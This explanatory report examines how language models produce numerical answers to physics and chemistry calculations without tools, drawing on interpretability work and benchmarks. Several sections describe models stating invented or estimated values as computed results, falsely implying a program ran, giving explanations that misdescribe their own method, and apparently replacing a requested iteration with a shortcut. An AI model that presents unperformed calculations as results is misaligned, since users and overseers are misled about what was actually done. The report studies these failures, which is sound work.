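# Confabulated numerical answers from language models asked to compute physical quantities without tools

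## Four ways a language model can arrive at a number

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People ask these models for prose, and also for physical quantities that have to be calculated, such as the energy of a molecule, the path of a projectile or the solution of a differential equation. A model without access to a calculator or other program will often still reply with a precise-looking value, sometimes without doing the calculation. Researchers call this kind of made-up output confabulation, a term borrowed from psychiatry.

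Suppose a chemist gives a language model the coordinates of a water molecule, with both O–H bonds 0.96 ångström long and an angle of 104.5° between them, and asks for its energy by the Hartree–Fock method, a basic method of quantum chemistry, in the cc-pVDZ basis set. The model replies "−76.026633 hartree". (The hartree is the atomic unit of energy, about 627.5 kilocalories per mole.) The number is right. The tutorial for Psi4, a free quantum-chemistry program, gives −76.02663273410671 for the same molecule. But the chemist can't tell from the reply whether the model recalled the digits from a web page, estimated them, worked them out in written steps, or copied them from the output of a program.

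### What the chemist is asking for

"Hartree–Fock, cc-pVDZ" is a level of theory, meaning a method for treating the electrons together with a set of mathematical functions (the basis set) from which a program builds their orbitals. No simple formula gives the energy, because the electrons repel one another and the position of each depends on all the rest. Programs therefore use a repeated calculation. *HF*, Parrish and Gonthier's chapter of the same program's manual, sets out the steps. The program starts with a guess at the electron density, which describes how the electrons spread over the molecule. From the density it builds the average field in which each electron moves. It solves for the orbitals in that field, and these give a new density. It repeats these steps until the energy and the density stop changing by more than a set amount. The method is called "self-consistent" because the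 field and the density then reproduce each other.

In the chapter's example, an oxygen molecule, the first full round gives −149.595 hartree. The eighth gives −149.62694, and by then successive rounds differ by less than a billionth of a hartree. Four more rounds with slower, exact integrals change the answer to −149.62731. The loop can also fail, for instance by alternating between two energies.

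Density functional theory (DFT), the standard method for computing the energy of a molecule or crystal from its atoms and their positions, uses the same loop. It calculates the energy from the electron density, with an approximate formula for the part of the electrons' interaction that has no known exact formula. Many such approximations exist, and they give different energies for the same atoms, so an energy is incomplete unless its level of theory is stated. A force field is much cruder. It leaves out the electrons, treats the atoms roughly as balls on springs, and adds up simple terms for stretched bonds, bent angles, twists and close contacts.

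The −76.03 hartree for water is a total energy, measured relative to a state with all the nuclei and electrons infinitely far apart. Chemists more often want a relative energy, the difference in energy between two arrangements of the same atoms. Conformers, the shapes a molecule can take by rotating about its bonds, often differ by only a few kilocalories per mole, or a few thousandths of a hartree.

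This affects grading, because a grader usually accepts any answer whose relative error is within some tolerance, say 1%. Relative error is the answer's distance from the reference value divided by the size of the reference value. If the model had answered "−76", its relative error would have been 0.035%, but it would have been wrong by almost 17 kilocalories per mole, several times the typical gap between conformers. A 1% tolerance on this total energy would allow an error of 477 kilocalories per mole.

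### Recall, estimate, written work, tool

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each run through the model's layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. The model then adds that token to the text and runs again. It therefore produces a figure such as −76.026633 in pieces, over several passes.

The simplest way is recall, in which a model reproduces digits from its training data. The Psi4 tutorial is on the public web, and pages like it go into training data.

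An estimate rests on partial reasoning. The model might start from a remembered round figure for water and adjust it. For the relative energy of two conformers, it might count hydrogen bonds, since each one within a molecule typically lowers the energy by a few kilocalories per mole. Such estimates can be informative. In *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models only the coordinates of 30 conformers for each of 27 molecules and asked them to rank the conformers by stability without tools. They compared the rankings with energies from r²SCAN-3c, a DFT method, on a scale where 0 is random order and 1 is perfect agreement. Models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly scored near 0. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.67 and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.61, not far below one general-purpose force field at 0.72, though a better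 force field scored 0.93.

Written work is a calculation that the model carries out in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. Each line becomes part of the text for the next pass, so the model can build on it. A projectile problem takes perhaps a dozen lines. The calculation for the water molecule uses 24 basis functions in cc-pVDZ and needs a repulsion integral for every combination of four of them. That comes to 45,150 integrals after removing duplicates, too many to write out in a reply of ordinary length.

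A tool is a program outside the model, such as a code interpreter, solver or database, whose output the model can read. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software runs the program and inserts the result into the text, and the model copies the number into its reply. Whether the model has a tool depends on how the assistant was set up, and users easily get this wrong. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines logs from 2023 and 2024 of a free chat service that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with no tools connected. In 84 programming-related conversations users asked it to run code, and in 85 they treated it as a calculator.

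### Why the reply does not give the origin away

The precision of a number is a poor guide to how the model arrived at it. The Psi4 tutorial advises that two runs should agree only to about six decimal places. Elsewhere on the page, it gives the same energy for the same geometry as −76.026632734857, which differs from the first value at the tenth decimal. A reply that matched one printed value to fourteen decimals would look more like copying than a fresh calculation. To six decimals, a recalled value and a computed one are the same. An estimate would match that closely only by luck, but a reader without the reference value couldn't tell if it was wrong.

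A correct answer does not show how the model arrived at it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model may well give the correct output of a short beginner's program without running it, because its training data contain so many similar programs, and that nothing in the reply shows that no program ran. Even a controlled test can leave the method unknown. In a side experiment, Semakin and colleagues showed 13 models a single conformer of each of 25 molecules and asked how far its energy was above the molecule's lowest energy. They told the models to recall the compound from training data if they could, to reason from its shape if they could not, and to reply with only one number. The answers were inaccurate and did not show which method the model had used.

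The written steps above a number help show how the model reached it, but less than they seem to. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models 75 problems in quantum field theory and found correct answers whose written reasoning did not support them, though less often in the stronger models. Semakin and colleagues reran their ranking task on one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, after removing the examples of chemical effects from the prompt. Its explanations then used hydrogen-bonding vocabulary 32% less often, but the accuracy of its rankings did not change significantly. They call written explanations "an imperfect window" on how a model reaches its ranking, which seems fair.

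### What makes a value confabulated

A confabulated value is a number that a model states as the result of a calculation that never took place, without marking the number as a guess. The definition depends on how the number was produced, not on whether it is correct.

Suppose the chemist's bonds had been 1.00 ångström long and the model had still answered −76.026633. The digits would come from a real calculation, but for a different geometry, so the value would be confabulated as an answer to this request. With the original bond length, the same reply could be a recalled value, since somebody did once run that calculation. "Around −76 hartree, judging from similar calculations" is an honest estimate. If a model invents six decimals, the value is confabulated even if they happen to be correct.

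Wrong numbers often have an ordinary explanation, such as an error in the calculation or a wrong input to a solver. In one of the logs that O'Brien and colleagues read, a user asked for the effective temperature of the Earth. The model worked through the calculation and got about 0.6002 kelvin, where the conventional result is roughly 255. Judging from the log, the model really did compute this number, but the calculation went badly wrong.

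Most writing on AI would call made-up numbers "hallucinations". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use that word for plausible falsehoods and note that it has little to do with hallucination in people, which is perceptual. *Confabulation* (2024) gives a related reason to prefer "confabulation": the word does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences. In medicine, confabulation means a false account that fills a gap in memory, without intent to deceive. Both words normally apply only to false statements, but in this report a confabulated value can be true.

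*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival technical definition. It tests a model by asking each question again in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. If the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt, the error is classed as a confabulation. If any version of the question produces the correct answer, the error is called a "semantic illusion", on the ground that the model had access to the knowledge. This test is sensible for facts and takes fairly little compute, since the labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases. It suits numbers less well because thirty guesses at a relative energy of a few kilocalories per mole, under a loose tolerance, may well include a hit. A single hit would take the answer out of the confabulation class even though nothing had computed it. Defining the term by the answer's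 origin avoids that problem, but being certain of the origin requires a record of what actually ran, and the reply alone is usually grounds only for suspicion.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts a false answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) draws a similar distinction between lying and hallucination. A model that has neither computed nor recalled the energy of an unusual molecule has no correct value to conceal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that researchers have no working definition of a model's honesty where they cannot determine what it assesses to be true. A false claim to have run a program is harder to classify, because it concerns the model's own actions.

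### The position in late 2026

Strong models now get most textbook calculations right without tools. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check three public collections of problems, from undergraduate to olympiad level and beyond. After they removed faulty questions and corrected the grading, three leading models scored between 84.8% and 94.6% without tools. Of the 152 apparent failures the physicists examined, only four were the model's fault. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) found that o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 96% on introductory problems that needed no figure.

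Not every number from a language model is therefore invented. The problem is with calculations that are too long, too rare or too specialised. Length still mattered early in 2026. *PhysElite* (2026) reports that access to a Python interpreter raised the answer score of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, by 15 percentage points on 400 problems from an olympiad-level collection. Rarity mattered too. When the strong models that Liu and colleagues tested made errors, they sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question called for. Calculating the energy of a new molecule at a named level of theory tends to be long, rare and specialised, but a model can write down a plausible figure in a few tokens.

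## How a model calculates without tools, and where the calculation fails

A language model has no built-in calculator, so any arithmetic it can do without a tool is a skill it learned while being trained to predict text. Researchers have worked out in some detail how a few models add small whole numbers. Most calculations in physics and chemistry are far longer, so their success depends mainly on how many steps a model can complete before it makes a mistake.

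### Addition in a single forward pass

Each layer of the model has an attention part, which copies information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, in which thousands of simple units called neurons transform the information at each position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how these layers add numbers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6, so the researchers could follow which features switched on which others.

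For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", researchers found two parallel paths in the model. One estimates the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "a sum near 92". The other works out the last digit. In this path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" acts like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates "the sum ends in 5". Later layers combine the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

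The last-digit feature was active in unexpected places, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that handles 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature does the adding.

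When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the trace showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do them by a different process. Even when a model properly computes a number, its account of the method can be wrong.

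In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark give a geometric account of addition, based on three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a line for size with circles for remainders. On a circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. They call this the "Clock" algorithm.

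Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a circuit that does addition in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. One group of these neurons computes the sum's remainder after division by 2, and other groups do the same for 5 and 10. The model uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

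*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, the company behind the Llama study, suggests why a model would use several circles. On a circle with period 100, the numbers 16, 17 and 18 lie close together, so the circle gives only a rough position. A circle with period 2 separates 17 from its neighbours. Claude's two paths work similarly, with one computing a rough size and the other an exact remainder.

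These mechanisms work reliably only over a narrow range. On the month questions, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but right only 36.3% of the time over all sums up to 96. Feucht and colleagues found that the model often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into the right month. Even on questions that it answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, its internal state held the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of their tests.

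The detailed accounts deal with whole numbers up to about a hundred. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix is also involved in multiplication and integer division, but they worked out an algorithm only for addition. None of these studies describes a circuit for a logarithm, a square root or the product of two long decimals, and Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign of a calculation for cos(23423). The methods also have limits. Lindsey and colleagues say theirs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to steer the model's answers.

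At the end of each forward pass, the model's last layer assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. If the model has not computed the fourth decimal of a cosine, some digit will still be the most probable, and it will look the same as a computed digit.

### Why one pass allows only a few steps in a row

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and a pass goes through each of them once. In the month questions, the number to be added reaches the end of the prompt at about layer 15, the sum forms at layer 18, and the circle of months appears between layers 22 and 25. A second addition that needed the first result could not use the same 28 neurons, because the pass has already left layer 18, so the model would need another adding circuit in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a pass can complete when each step needs the previous result. Wider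 layers would allow more sums in parallel but would not raise this limit, because the neurons in a layer all work from the same input.

A model can complete a short chain of calculations in a single pass. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the 9 internally and reached 27 in the same pass. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how long a chain models can handle. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99, and asked for the total of a series of these words, which takes one lookup and one addition per word. Answering directly, even very large models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could not handle more than six words at 80% accuracy.

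A chain of thought gets around this limit. Once the model has written "9", the next pass starts at the first layer with the 9 already in the text. A model that writes a thousand tokens of working therefore makes a thousand passes through its layers. In the same test with written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

The test probably overstates somewhat how well the models do serial work, because a long sum can in theory be split into parts and done in parallel, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. The rounds of a self-consistent energy calculation can't be done in parallel, because each round needs the electron density from the one before.

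### How errors build up

If each step of a written calculation goes wrong with probability *e*, and the steps fail independently, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an average of one error per thousand steps, a 1,000-step calculation comes out right 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time.

| Steps | 1 error in 100 | 1 error in 1,000 | 1 error in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
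| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

By the same formula, a model can complete ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*) steps with probability *s*. At *e* = 0.001, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible calculation about ten times longer, so models that look equally good on short problems can differ greatly on long ones.

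Sinha and colleagues use the same formula and state its assumptions that the error rate is constant, errors are independent and no errors are repaired. Their experiments contradict the first two. They filled a model's conversation history with wrong answers at a chosen rate and measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell as the history contained more errors, even in larger models. They attribute this to the tendency of a model trained to continue text to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect.

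*LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long calculations without tools concentrate on a few hard steps. The formula can still be close if it uses the average error rate. If 990 steps never fail and ten steps each fail 5% of the time, the chance of finishing without an error is 60%, and the formula gives 61%. But that average rate is unreliable for another calculation, which may have many more hard steps.

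Self-checking makes the biggest difference. If a model catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, its error rate per step falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. This only works if the check doesn't repeat the original mistake. Comparing the rough size of a product with its factors will catch a misplaced decimal point, but redoing a line with the same misremembered constant will reproduce the error. Sinha and colleagues found that telling a model to verify its answers did not fully stop past errors from causing new ones.

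In the most demanding recent test, Pai and Xian (*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, September 2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, compute MD5. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint. It takes 64 rounds, and no known shortcut would let a model guess the result. Exact tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and copy four numbers of up to ten digits from one call to the next. With one hosting provider, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those were correct. By the formula above, the error rate was about 0.25% per call. Another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint, including some development runs that the researchers stopped. If those count as failures, the rate rises to about 0.8%.

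In a harder version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic in place of the exact tools, and the pair could still compute the fingerprint correctly. The second copy's typical error was to subtract the wrong multiple of 2³². It often detected this by comparing the sizes of the numbers, and a majority vote over three attempts removed most of the remaining errors. Full runs usually failed because the first copy passed on a wrong number.

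These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) also found that accuracy falls as arithmetic procedures get more complex, but it did not test any commercial frontier model. Current models can very likely handle harder calculations than GPT-5 could in 2025, but it is unclear how much harder.

### One power, worked through

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, reports that GLM-4.7, a model from Zhipu AI, worked without tools and calculated 0.9938⁵³ as 0.724583, which is slightly wrong. The expression comes from the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, which estimates kidney function, and the exponent is the patient's age.

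Logarithms turn the 52 multiplications into one:

- ln 0.9938 = −0.0062193
- 53 × (−0.0062193) = −0.32962
- e^(−0.32962) = 0.7192

GLM-4.7's value is 0.75% too high, and only the first of its six decimals is right. Even a crude shortcut, taking the logarithm of 0.9938 as −0.0062, gives 0.7199, which is only 0.1% off. The model didn't miscount the multiplications either, because its answer lies between 0.9938⁵² (0.7237) and 0.9938⁵¹ (0.7282). The published example gives only the result, so the model could have made a slip in a real calculation or produced plausible digits without any calculation.

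MedCalc-Bench, the source of the example, consists of 1,100 patient cases for 55 medical calculators. It accepts answers within 5% for formulas with a continuous result, so an error of 0.75% would normally be harmless. But Krohn-Grimberghe argues that several such errors in one formula can add up to a failure.

The audit suggests that arithmetic was a smaller problem than recalling formulas. When the prompt included the formula, GLM-4.7's accuracy rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 cases. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas and between 5 and 13 to arithmetic. These shares are rough. Both main models had access to Python, and the older one, GLM-4.6V, may have used it without being told to.

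Half-remembered formulas can also cause larger errors than bad arithmetic. The 2009 version of the CKD-EPI equation uses 0.993 where the 2021 version uses 0.9938. Raising 0.993 to the 53rd power gives 0.689, which is 4% too low for the 2021 version even with perfect arithmetic.

The reference answers were not fully reliable either. The audit found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators, including a misspelled variable that gave every patient with liver disease zero points for that condition.

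### Counting the work for a water molecule

The Hartree–Fock calculation for water needs 406 distinct repulsion integrals with STO-3G, the smallest basis in common use, compared with 45,150 with cc-pVDZ. STO-3G uses seven functions for water, five on the oxygen atom and one on each hydrogen. Each integral describes the repulsion between two clouds of charge, and a pair of basis functions defines each cloud. Seven functions form 7 × 8 / 2 = 28 distinct pairs, and 28 pairs combine into 28 × 29 / 2 = 406 distinct integrals.

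Each STO-3G function is a sum of three Gaussian curves, so an integral over four functions expands into 3⁴ = 81 terms. Every term requires exponentials, a square root and a special function related to the error function of statistics. Because the water molecule is flat, 132 of the 406 integrals are exactly zero. The other 274 together contain 22,194 terms.

All of this comes before the first iteration. Each iteration then builds a table of 28 distinct entries, each a sum over 49 elements of the density, and solves a seven-by-seven matrix problem for the new orbitals.

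Even if each term counts as a single step, which understates the work, a model would need an error rate below about 1 in 32,000 per term to have an even chance of getting all the integrals right. At 30 tokens per term, the integrals alone would take about 670,000 tokens. A model that gives a Hartree–Fock energy for water after a page of reasoning did not get the number by doing this calculation in text.

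### An iterative solution written out in text

Power-flow calculations for electricity grids have the same self-consistent structure but are small enough to write out. Chen, Huang and Sun (2026) tested three models on a three-node grid in *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*. One node has a generator at a fixed voltage, the other two have loads, and a line joins each pair of nodes. The model has to calculate how much power the generator must supply. That depends on the line losses, which depend on the voltages, which depend on the power that flows.

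The Gauss–Seidel method solves this by guessing the voltages and correcting them one node at a time:

V_i(new) = (1 / Y_ii) × [ (P_i − jQ_i) / V_i* − Σ Y_ij V_j ]

V_i is the complex voltage at node *i*, and V_i* is its complex conjugate. The Y values describe the lines, and the sum runs over the other nodes. P_i is the real power, which does useful work, entering the grid at the node, and Q_i is the reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing any. The rounds continue until the voltages change by less than 0.0001, which takes roughly ten rounds for a grid this small.

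In January 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote 50 such problems with random loads and lines and gave each to the models in four formats. They then repeated the experiment with 100 new problems. The table shows the share of answers within 5% of the correct value.

| Model | Prompt | 50 problems | 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short description | 54% | 18% |
| | Description and worked example | 40% | 39% |
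| | Numbered procedure | 16% | 53% |
| | Structured data (JSON) | 22% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All four formats | 38% | 37–38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | All four formats | 0–2% | 0–1% |

At best, only 10% of Gemini's answers were within 1% of the correct value, the accuracy Chen and colleagues would expect of a solver. They first concluded that elaborate prompts hurt Gemini, but its best format in the first round was its worst in the second. Each problem was run only once, so the ranking of formats doesn't mean much, though the overall level of accuracy is better supported.

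Iterative methods tolerate errors better than (1 − *e*)ⁿ suggests. Each round moves the voltages toward the same solution, so later rounds mostly correct an error made in an early one. But an error in the initial line data or the final power calculation stays in the answer.

Claude's errors look systematic. With the numbered procedure, it missed all 21 questions about reactive power by more than 20%, so the 19 answers within 5% must all have come from the 29 questions about real power. Adding up the loads and ignoring the lines would produce this pattern. In a typical problem with average lines and loads of 225 megawatts and 115 megavars (the unit of reactive power) at each of the two nodes, the correct answers are about 468 megawatts and 317 megavars. The shortcut gives 450 megawatts, which is 4% low, and 230 megavars, which is 27% low.

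So Claude may have added the loads, even though the prompt asked for a table of iterations. A repeated mistake in the last step could also explain the errors, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If Claude did add the loads, its answers were estimates, and presenting them as the result of an iteration would make them confabulated.

### Harder problems, and right answers by wrong routes

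*QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 350 chemistry problems with numerical answers. The weaker models were less accurate on harder problems. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, fell from 36.2% on easy problems to 16.0% on difficult ones. But o3, the best model overall, scored 58.6% on easy problems, 43.2% on medium ones and 48.7% on difficult ones. Xie and colleagues had sorted the problems by the length of the question, which is a poor guide to the length of the calculation. A question as short as "Find the Hartree–Fock energy of water" requires a long calculation.

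In *TPS-CalcBench*, Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026) took 420 problems from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flow, a subject engineers use to design heat shields. They sorted the problems into levels by the work involved, from putting numbers into one formula to doing a few rounds of iteration. An AI judge scored the written solutions from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near 80 on the first three levels and fell to 58 on the last. GPT-5.2 went from 93.5 to 77.4 over the first three levels, then scored 98.0 on the last. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to a group of derivations at that level, which the GPT models wrote out well.

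GPT-5.2 gave the most accurate numbers of the models tested. Its answers were within 1% of the correct value on 51.9% of the problems and within 10% on another 29.0%. Giving it a calculator raised the share within 1% by only about five percentage points. The most common error across the models was choosing the wrong formula, which made up about 18% of the errors the judge labelled. Invented laws, constants and other fabrications made up about 14%. The error percentages are uncertain because many of the judge's reports were cut off before they listed any errors.

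If a model actually calculates a number from a wrong formula, the number is wrong but not confabulated. A bad method can also lead to a correct answer. One of the problems is to prove that certain aerodynamic coefficients stop depending on speed at very high speeds. GPT-5.2 reached the right conclusion from a theory that holds only up to about three times the speed of sound. The judge gave it 20 out of 100, while GLM-5 used the proper high-speed theory and got full marks. A grader that checked only the conclusion would have marked both correct. The same can happen with a number, for instance when two mistakes cancel or the model has memorized the textbook's answer.

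## Energies and properties stated from a described molecule

A model can get a molecule's total energy almost right without solving any equations, because the energies of the separate atoms add up to nearly all of it. The small remainder is harder to estimate, and it is usually what chemists want.

### Water's total energy from its atoms

In a typical DFT calculation an isolated oxygen atom has an energy of about −75.06 hartree and a hydrogen atom about −0.50. The atoms release energy when they join, so the molecule's energy is lower than their sum. A model can allow for this with the textbook figure of roughly 110 kilocalories per mole for each O–H bond:

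- atoms: −75.06 + 2 × (−0.50) = −76.06
- bonds: −2 × 110 / 627.5 = −0.35
- total: −76.41

A typical DFT total energy for water is near −76.4 hartree. The energies of the isolated atoms add up to within 0.5% of that, and correcting for the bonds leaves an error smaller than most graders would check for.

Researchers use the same bookkeeping in earnest. To get reference energies for small molecules, *Machine-learned Laplacian-level density functional from exact exchange-correlation potentials and energies* (2026) combines highly accurate atomic energies with the atomization energy, which is the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into atoms:

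E(molecule) = Σ n_A E_A − AE

Here n_A is the number of atoms of element A, E_A is the energy of one such atom, and AE is the atomization energy. The formula is exact, so the accuracy of the answer depends on the inputs. For example, twice the average O–H bond energy is a rough estimate of water's atomization energy.

Even a 0.1% error in water's total energy is about 48 kilocalories per mole, many times the strength of a hydrogen bond between two water molecules.

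The level of theory also matters at this scale. Common DFT methods and basis sets give water a total energy between about −76.3 and −76.5 hartree, a range of about 125 kilocalories per mole. If a model writes "−76.4187 hartree" without naming a method, nobody can show that the number is wrong, because some combination of method and basis set may well give it. The Hartree–Fock value of −76.027 hartree is outside this range but correct for that method.

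The recipe cannot distinguish between conformers of a molecule, because they have the same atoms and bonds and so get the same energy. For example, 3-methylhexane-1,4-diol, which has nine non-hydrogen atoms, has a total energy of about −427 hartree by this method. If two of its conformers differ by 2 kilocalories per mole, that difference is less than eight millionths of the total. A model would need to get about six figures right in both totals for their difference to show which conformer is more stable.

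### Putting conformers in order

Semakin and colleagues asked models to rank conformers instead of stating total energies. That diol was one of the 27 molecules in the task, which covered 810 conformers. The models had to explain each ranking, and each model saw every molecule three times, with the conformers in a different order each time. Since 25 of the molecules came from a public dataset, the researchers rotated every conformer, which changes the printed coordinates but not the molecule. They generated conformers for the other two molecules because no public data contained them.

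They scored only pairs of conformers at least 2.0 kilocalories per mole apart, because they trusted the DFT energies at that gap. On a sample of ten molecules, a more accurate method that takes much more computation put all 1,213 such pairs in the same order as DFT. If a model gets *C* pairs in the right order and *D* in the wrong order, its score is (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*). A score of 0.67 means that about 84% of the pairs were in the right order, averaged over the molecules.

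| | Score on all 3,802 pairs | Share in the right order | Score on 2,997 pairs with equal hydrogen-bond counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.67 | 84% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.61 | 81% | 0.55 |
| UFF (force field, 1992) | 0.23 | 62% | 0.42 |
| GFN-FF (force field, 2020) | 0.72 | 86% | 0.66 |
| MMFF94 (force field, 1996) | 0.93 | 97% | 0.93 |

UFF does badly partly because the version used here leaves out electrical attraction, which accounts for most of the effect of a hydrogen bond. The researchers also told UFF and MMFF94 which atoms are bonded to which, as both methods require, while the language models had to work this out from the coordinates.

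In 805 of the pairs, one conformer has more hydrogen bonds than the other, and that conformer is the more stable one in 715 of them (89%). GPT-5 was the first model to get nearly all of these 715 pairs right, outperforming MMFF94, and many later models did the same.

In the remaining 90 pairs, the conformer with more hydrogen bonds has the higher energy, and the same models do far worse than chance. GPT-6 Astra scored −0.72, which means it ordered only about 14% of these pairs correctly. Every other model that beat MMFF94 on the 715 pairs scored −0.75 or lower on the 90. A model that always preferred the conformer with more hydrogen bonds would score exactly 1 on the 715 pairs and −1 on the 90, so the strong models are close to following that rule. A proper energy calculation also includes the energy penalty of forming a hydrogen bond, such as the strain of bending a chain far enough to bring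 its ends together. The 90 pairs are also hard for fast, approximate physics. GFN-FF, which does calculate an energy, was close to random on them, but it did not reverse most of them as the strong models did.

The rule does not help with the 2,997 pairs that have equal hydrogen-bond counts. GPT-6 Astra matched GFN-FF on these pairs, which is the best evidence that the strongest models estimate something beyond hydrogen bonds. This evidence is weaker than the averages suggest because scores vary so much from molecule to molecule. GPT-6 Astra's average lead over UFF on these pairs was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.57, and no model in the study was significantly better than UFF on them.

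GPT-6 Astra's 81 rankings cost about $103, or $1.27 each, and were less accurate than those of a 1996 force field that takes a fraction of a second on a laptop.

### Stating one energy

In a side experiment, Semakin and colleagues asked 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, to state the relative energy of a single conformer. The estimates were inaccurate, and the errors were not strongly related to how well a model ranked conformers.

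A model can rank energies correctly even when its values are badly wrong. Suppose three conformers have relative energies of 0, 2 and 4 kilocalories per mole, and a model overestimates the effect that separates them and gives 0, 6 and 12. The order is still correct, but the last value is 8 kilocalories per mole too high.

The two tasks also differ in other ways. The ranking prompt shows 30 conformers side by side and asks for a step-by-step analysis, while the energy prompt shows only one. The model therefore has to work out the molecule's most stable shape before it can estimate how far above it in energy the given conformer lies. The reference energies in the side experiment came from the public dataset, not from the DFT calculations behind the ranking scores. Each model gave only one answer for each of 25 molecules. For these reasons, the experiment can't show how much of the failure comes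 from turning a ranking into a number and how much from having no other conformers for comparison.

A model can rank energies usefully and still be unable to give an accurate value for any one of them. A chemist could reasonably use GPT-6 Astra's ranking to decide which conformers to calculate first, but could not reasonably put its figure for one of them in a table. The figure was not confabulated, because the prompt asked for an estimate, but it would have been if the model had presented it as a DFT result.

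### Recall, chemical knowledge and worked examples

A model that predicts a molecule's property may reproduce a published value memorized in training, or it may have learned in training how structure relates to the property. If the prompt contains molecules with known values, the model may also infer that relationship from them. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by hiding more and more information from the model. They tested nine models from 2025, three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

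The models received molecules as SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of characters, usually without the hydrogens. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. The three datasets covered solubility in water, lipophilicity (how strongly a compound prefers an oily solvent to water) and, in QM7, atomization energies calculated with DFT. Each prompt contained 0, 60 or 1,000 examples.

The researchers blinded three parts of the prompt. They replaced the name of the property with "molecular property", and later with "sample property". They inverted the values and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. In the most heavily blinded versions, they also replaced every character of the SMILES strings with another, so that the pattern of branches and rings remained but carbon no longer had its usual symbol.

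The table shows correlations with the true values, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The last row shows results for a simple statistical model that predicts only from how often each character occurs in the SMILES string.

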